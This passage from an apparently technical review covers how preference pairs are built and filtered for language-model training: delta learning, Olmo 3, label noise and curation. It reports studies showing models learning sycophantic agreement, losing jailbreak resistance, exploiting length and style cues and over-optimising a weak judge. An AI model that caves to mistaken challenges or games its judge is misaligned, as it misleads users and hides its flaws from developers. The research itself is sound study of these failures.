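Pairs can also be too good for the student model. When the better answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the worse ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, the student ended up below its starting score. Both answers became less probable during training. The pair loss allows this because halving the better answer's probability still widens the relative gap if the worse answer's probability falls to a quarter of its earlier value. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's,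 since training then pushes the student away from good behaviour.

Two later studies tested the method on harder tasks. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that it also works for reasoning. Imitating a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made the student worse, but pairing them with a 3-billion-parameter model's solutions provided a useful signal. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), however, reports that pairs from two search models of similar sizes lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on questions that require several facts.

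*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* also measured how often the larger model's answer is better. Only about a fifth of the pairs contained one correct answer and one incorrect one. In those pairs, the larger model was right 84% to 89% of the time on search tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks, so the size rule mislabels about a third of these reasoning pairs. Training can still work because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, but the wrong labels cancel out many of the correct ones.

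### From an experiment to Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning to train Olmo 3, a family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers' reasoning model got worse when they fine-tuned it further on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, one of the few models whose reasoning is public. They concluded that they were "approaching saturation on learning from imitation". They then paired the same Qwen3-32B responses with the worst responses they could get, and preference tuning on these pairs improved the model on a wide range of tests.

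This differs from pairing two weak models because Qwen3-32B is a strong model. The developers still depended on good responses, but they got more out of them by adding bad ones, because a response that no longer helps as a demonstration can still be useful in a comparison.

For the 7-billion-parameter version without extended reasoning, about half of the 260,000 preference pairs compared a response from Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters. In nearly all the others, GPT-4.1 chose between responses from a pool of 23 models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that this stage also taught the model sycophantic agreement.

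### What else the contrast carries

Blank and colleagues asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, challenged each answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often a model switched to a wrong answer. For Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% before preference tuning to 32% afterwards.

Most of the increase came from the pairs made with the two Qwen3 models. The larger model gave in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, so preferring its responses also meant preferring those of the more compliant model. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's responses counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the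 trained model's rate.

The pairs looked harmless. Only 4% involved more than one exchange, and Blank and colleagues found no case of a response giving in to a mistaken correction. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the habit, which suggests that it came from small differences spread across the data. Imitating only the better responses produced less than half of the increase, so training on the contrast between better and worse responses amplified the flaw, just as it can amplify an improvement.

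Geng and colleagues had noticed something similar with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safety training. Qwen 2.5 3B was easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and training on pairs from the two models lowered the Tülu 3 model's resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%. The difference between the paired models can't fully explain this, because the larger Llama model was harder to jailbreak than the smaller one, and training on their pairs still lowered resistance to 82.0%. The researchers suspect that the training prompts, which were the same in all the datasets, contributed to the drops.

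Superficial differences in style can also crowd out the useful part of the signal. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well a model could pick the better response by checking for a single feature, such as bullet points. If the feature appears in a share *a* of one model's responses and a share *b* of the other's, the answer is:

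`accuracy = 1/2 + |a − b| / 2`

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, checking for bullet points identifies the larger model's response 80% of the time. A preference model can then reduce its loss a lot without learning anything about quality, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help.

In one dataset made with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the supposedly better response was longer in 82% of pairs. Two OLMo 2 models produced responses of similar length, but they formatted maths answers differently enough to help a classifier tell them apart. When Curci and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model on pairs from several such sources, its average score on four tests fell by 0.14 points. Training on the original preference data, which came from many models and a judge, raised the average by 4.80 points.

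These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the original preference data for both Tülu 3 and a larger OLMo 2 model. Length may partly explain the conflict. In Geng and colleagues' most successful dataset, the better responses were slightly shorter than the worse ones on average, so a model couldn't succeed by writing more. But length doesn't explain why the OLMo 2 pairs worked poorly for Curci and colleagues, since the responses in those pairs also differed little in length.

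In 2021, Askell and colleagues suspected that preference models pick up trivial features such as length. When they pre-trained preference models on large web datasets with the pair loss alone, the models adapted poorly to new tasks. Adding an imitation loss on the better text in each pair consistently helped, and the combination also worked better than the imitation loss alone. They suggest that predicting the text forced the models to learn more substantial features of language.

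Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models instead of two, so that no single style always belonged to the better response. In each pair, they treated the response from the model with better test results as the better one. This increased the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one small Qwen model and from 0.82 to 2.00 for a Gemma model. A third model improved slightly and a fourth did not. All four gained much less than they did from the original data, in which a judge had compared the individual responses.

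## Quality and quantity among the comparisons themselves

Comparisons make weak responses usable, but developers still have to choose between quality and quantity. They can train on a small set of reliable preference pairs or on a much larger set with many doubtful labels.

### What makes a pair good

A good preference pair has a correct label, a clear difference between its two responses, and a request similar to those that users will send. The responses themselves don't have to be good, so a summary that deserves a 3 on the scale from 1 to 7 and one that deserves a 2 can make a good pair. Two summaries that both deserve a 7 make a poor pair, because a labeler can only guess which is better. A 7 and a 3 make a harmful pair if the label marks the 3 as better, even though one of the summaries is excellent.

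*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tests preference pairs in which both responses have the same score. The researchers used DPO to train a Llama and a Mistral base model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which both responses scored high, and separately on 2,000 in which both scored low. They evaluated the models mainly with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares a system's answers to 805 questions with reference answers. After correcting for length, the Llama model won 2.7% of comparisons when trained on the high-scoring pairs and 2.9% when trained on the low-scoring ones. The Mistral model won 4.2% and 3.3%. Good responses therefore don't make up for the lack of a difference between them, but the test doesn't show how much their quality matters when there is a difference to learn from.

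The request also affects the pair of answers being compared. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback requests by quality and had a Llama model answer each several times. Better requests made strong answers more likely, which gave DPO more good behaviour to reinforce. They also led to fewer of the very bad answers that can make a comparison too easy.

### The cost of wrong labels

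A pair with a reversed label cancels a correct one. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, the average signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, while the random variation between pairs stays about the same. For pairs of similar responses, this gives a rough exchange rate between quality and quantity:

`equivalent number of correct pairs = number of pairs × (1 − 2e)²`

| Share of labels that are wrong | What 100,000 pairs are worth |
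|---|---|
| 10% | 64,000 |
| 20% | 36,000 |
| 30% | 16,000 |
| 40% | 4,000 |

By this measure, 20,000 correct pairs are better than 100,000 with 30% wrong labels. The formula applies only to random mistakes. If labelers consistently make the same mistake, extra pairs reinforce it in the model.

Public datasets may contain many wrong labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, rescored five public datasets with an independent preference model. The model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of them. Some of the disagreements must be near ties or mistakes by the model, so the true error rate could be lower.

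Preference models can tolerate a lot of random error. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed labels in four datasets and found little effect on accuracy until 30% to 40% were reversed. With 30% reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. Keeping only 79% can leave a model barely better than guessing, which gets half the pairs right. A model that started at 70% accuracy, for example, would fall to about 55%.

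Reversed labels move the scores closer together even when the order of the responses stays the same. Suppose the better response in a pair should win 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. If 30% of labels are reversed, it wins only 65% of the time, and the best-fitting gap is 0.63. As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, their models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

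### Small gains from more pairs

The same study measured the effect of dataset size. The largest average gains came from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where doubling the number of pairs raised accuracy on similar pairs by 2.4% to 4.7%. The larger models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones. On RewardBench, a broader test of preference models, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score.

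The source of the pairs mattered more. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations collected by Anthropic. SafeRLHF was the best dataset for safety questions at every size, while UltraFeedback was best for chat and HH-RLHF for reasoning. So a dataset can be good for one purpose and poor for another, even if all its labels are correct.

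Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a mathematical reason for the small gains. They treat preference learning as a search for the best of many random responses. Ranking 100 responses by comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, and if quality follows a normal distribution, the best is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Ranking 1,000 responses takes 499,500 comparisons, and the best is about 3.2 standard deviations above average. A hundred times as many comparisons therefore raises the gain by less than a third. Their general rule is:

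`improvement is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of log M and K)`

M is the number of pairs, and K measures how far training moves the model from its starting point. When M is small, a large K brings no further benefit, and the model may learn to exploit mistakes in the preference model. Extra pairs are wasted if K is small.

They tested the rule by training preference models on up to 300,000 pairs, labeled by a larger preference model with 70 billion parameters instead of by people. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results, and it also held with noisy labels. But all the pairs came from 1,000 requests, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of covering new kinds of request.

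Larger collections can still help with some tasks. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from public forums. The models became steadily better at spotting deceptive answers as data and model size increased. The larger models also improved on questions with definite answers. Agreement with subjective preferences showed no such trend, perhaps because more pairs can't settle disagreements between people.

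### Cleaning 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest effort to combine quality with quantity. The company Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million to train a family of preference models.

In the first of two stages, people checked a small set of pairs under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it. The researchers trained a preference model, found the checked pairs it got wrong, and retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs for each. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with human-labelled examples as a guide. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. Fewer than 500,000 went through full human checking, and at the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for nine months, the number would be closer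 to 100,000.

The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers trained a separate preference model on only the human-checked pairs. They then used this model, the best model from the first stage, and the language-model judges to decide which of the remaining labels to trust. When people later checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels this process had kept.

An experiment on the first stage compares ways of treating the same pool of pairs. The scores are averages over several tests of preference models.

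| Treatment of the added pairs | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | **83.0** |

The last row uses pairs corrected by swapping the two responses in a mislabelled pair. Liu and colleagues recovered many rejected pairs this way, and human checkers agreed with 92% of the reversals they sampled. Imitation learning doesn't offer this option, because changing the label on a bad demonstration doesn't make it a good one.

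The effort spent on each label also mattered. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points. Labels made with extra guidance about each request and the full checking procedure raised it by 3.2 points.

Simply merging existing datasets was no better than using the best one alone. A preference model trained on 39 public datasets averaged 68.9 on seven tests, while one trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4. The half-point difference is too small to show that merging does harm. Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the curated pairs, averaged 85.8.

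In an earlier version of the project, 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved scores, while training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding more curated pairs kept raising scores, with the biggest gains in the second stage, so quantity helped once the labels were good enough. A developer with a limited budget could start with careful human labels and use them to clean a larger collection.

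### Choosing a tenth of the pairs

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and discarded 90% of UltraFeedback. They selected pairs in which the two responses differed widely both in their scores from an existing preference model and in their DPO scores from a small language model that they trained on 2,000 random pairs.

They convert each gap into a probability that the label is correct, then combine the two:

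`combined = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))`

If both sources give 0.9, the combined probability is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.5, so the pair ranks lower. The rule keeps the pairs with the highest combined probabilities. The two sources were only weakly correlated, so their agreement is more informative than a large gap from one of them.

The table compares training on about 6,000 selected pairs with training on the full dataset. Each cell gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, followed by the uncorrected one.

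| Starting model | All pairs | Selected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, base | 17.3 / 15.3 | 19.5 / 19.1 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 28.6 / 26.5 | 30.0 / 30.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 18.0 / 18.8 | 26.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 39.7 / 38.2 | 46.2 / 43.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | 50.0 / 46.8 | 50.2 / 49.7 |

The paper reports improvements of 3 to 8 points. That range matches the larger of the two gains for each model, but the individual gains range from 0.2 to 8.0. Every gain is positive, so discarding nine pairs in ten did no harm here. For the base Llama model, a random tenth of the pairs gave a length-corrected rate of only 12.3%, so the benefit came from the selection and not from the smaller size.

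Results on other data varied. On the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, the win rate was 83% with 2,000 selected pairs and 37% with the full dataset. On HH-RLHF, the full dataset did slightly better than the selected pairs, with a win rate of 92% against 90%.

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by calculating how much the loss measured on a sample of pairs typically differs from its true average. This error was smaller for pairs with large, consistent preference differences, and filtering for such pairs improved preference models built on three open models. For reasoning tasks, *Decomposing the Delta* found that training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality worked as well as training on the full set of 16,500, and sometimes better.

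Clear preferences also help in theory. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, derived a limit on regret, meaning how much quality a system loses by choosing the response that a learned preference model scores highest. Their parameter α runs from 0, where the best response may barely beat the others, to 1, where it wins clearly:

`regret ≤ constant × (squared error of the scores)^(1/(3 − 2α))`

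With a squared error of 0.01, and leaving out the constant, the limit is 0.22 when α is 0, 0.1 when α is 0.5, and close to 0.01 when α is near 1. The same imperfect scores do less damage when the best response stands out. But α describes how clear people's preferences are in the situations the system will face, so discarding ambiguous pairs from the training data doesn't raise α.

### When selection doesn't help

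*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting in which the model being trained keeps writing new responses, and a judge labels some of the resulting pairs. The paper tested choosing requests on which the model was uncertain, then pairs of responses that the model itself scored far apart. This gave no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some severe failures in Gemma-2B, the most fragile model tested.

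Their method chose pairs before anyone had labelled them, so it couldn't remove wrong labels. Deng and colleagues compare existing labels with two other sources, which may be why their rule did better. They also improved results with freshly written responses by keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs per round. These results suggest that checking labels helps more than guessing in advance which pairs will be informative.

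Selection can also reduce coverage. Djuhera and colleagues first built a set of 170,000 pairs by filtering five datasets for good requests and trustworthy labels. A Llama model trained on it averaged 54.2 on 14 tests, barely above the 54.0 for the best original dataset, and did worse on code and following instructions. They then added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and 3,000 on reasoning and finding information, accepting requests of only average quality, and the average rose to 56.0. The stricter filter had removed some of the pairs needed for this gain, though the final set was still 30% smaller than the best original one.

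### The best response against the worst

When a model writes its own responses, the natural way to get a clear difference within a pair is to sample several, score them and pair the best with the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that taking more samples improves the pairs only up to a point. The table gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along with the average gap expected if scores are normally distributed.

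| Responses per request | Expected gap (standard deviations) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.7 | **46.9%** |
| 60 | 4.6 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 5.9 | 42.0% |

The training loss kept falling as the gap grew, while the model's answers got worse. Xiao and colleagues explain this as overfitting to outliers, because the loss on pairs with such huge gaps soon approaches zero. The worst of 400 responses, like a pair of very weak examples, may also teach the model only to avoid failures it almost never makes.

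To find a better rule, the researchers kept the best of 400 responses and varied the worse one. Using the lowest-scoring response gave a win rate of 42.0%, while using one about two standard deviations below the average gave 49.1%. An average response worked almost as well, at 48.2%. But when the worse response was two standard deviations above average, the win rate fell to 28.4%, so the gap in score between the two responses can be too small as well as too large.

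Their practical rule is to pair the best of all the samples with the worst of just five. With this rule, results generally improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below average, although in a normal distribution it averages only about 1.2 below. Its exact position seems to matter less than avoiding the extremes.

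This is consistent with the benefit of large gaps in UltraFeedback. Deng and colleagues chose among existing pairs, each drawn from a handful of responses, so few pairs would have contained a one-in-400 failure.

### Habits learned from the pairs

As Olmo 3's sycophancy showed, a tuned model learns whatever consistently separates the better responses from the worse ones. Deng and colleagues tested how far this goes by training Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs at a time. The tuned model won 91% of comparisons on the original AlpacaEval when trained on the pairs whose labels the preference model most strongly supported, and 26% when trained on those whose labels it most strongly contradicted. The training loss fell about equally fast in both cases, so a fast drop in loss does not show that the model is learning something good.

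A slight preference can become a strong habit. Suppose a model writes a long summary half the time and an equally good short one half the time, and labelers choose the long one in 60% of comparisons. A model that imitates the winners will write the long summary 60% of the time. For DPO, the loss is lowest when:

`odds of the long summary = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)`

With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model writes the long summary 98% of the time. With β at 0.5, it does so 69% of the time. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, but it still pushes the model towards a much stronger preference than the labelers had.

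When Deng and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on a Llama-3 base model's own responses, the average answer was 83% longer after the third round than after the first, or 58% longer when they used their selection rule. They didn't test what caused the increase, and the win rate rose even after correction for length, so some of the extra text may have been useful.

RM-Bench measures how easily style misleads a preference model by varying the style of correct and incorrect answers. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters chose the correct answer 89% of the time when style favoured it, but only 42% of the time when style favoured the incorrect one, which is worse than random guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on Skywork's curated pairs scored 97% and 87% in the same two cases, which suggests that better pairs can greatly reduce this bias.

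Oh and colleagues tested the effect of training models with a weak judge. They used DeBERTa, a small preference model, to label pairs about harmlessness. The resulting models often won more than 90% of comparisons according to that same judge, but some of them scored over 10 points lower than before on standard tests of knowledge and common sense, a decline that a developer looking only at the win rate would have missed.
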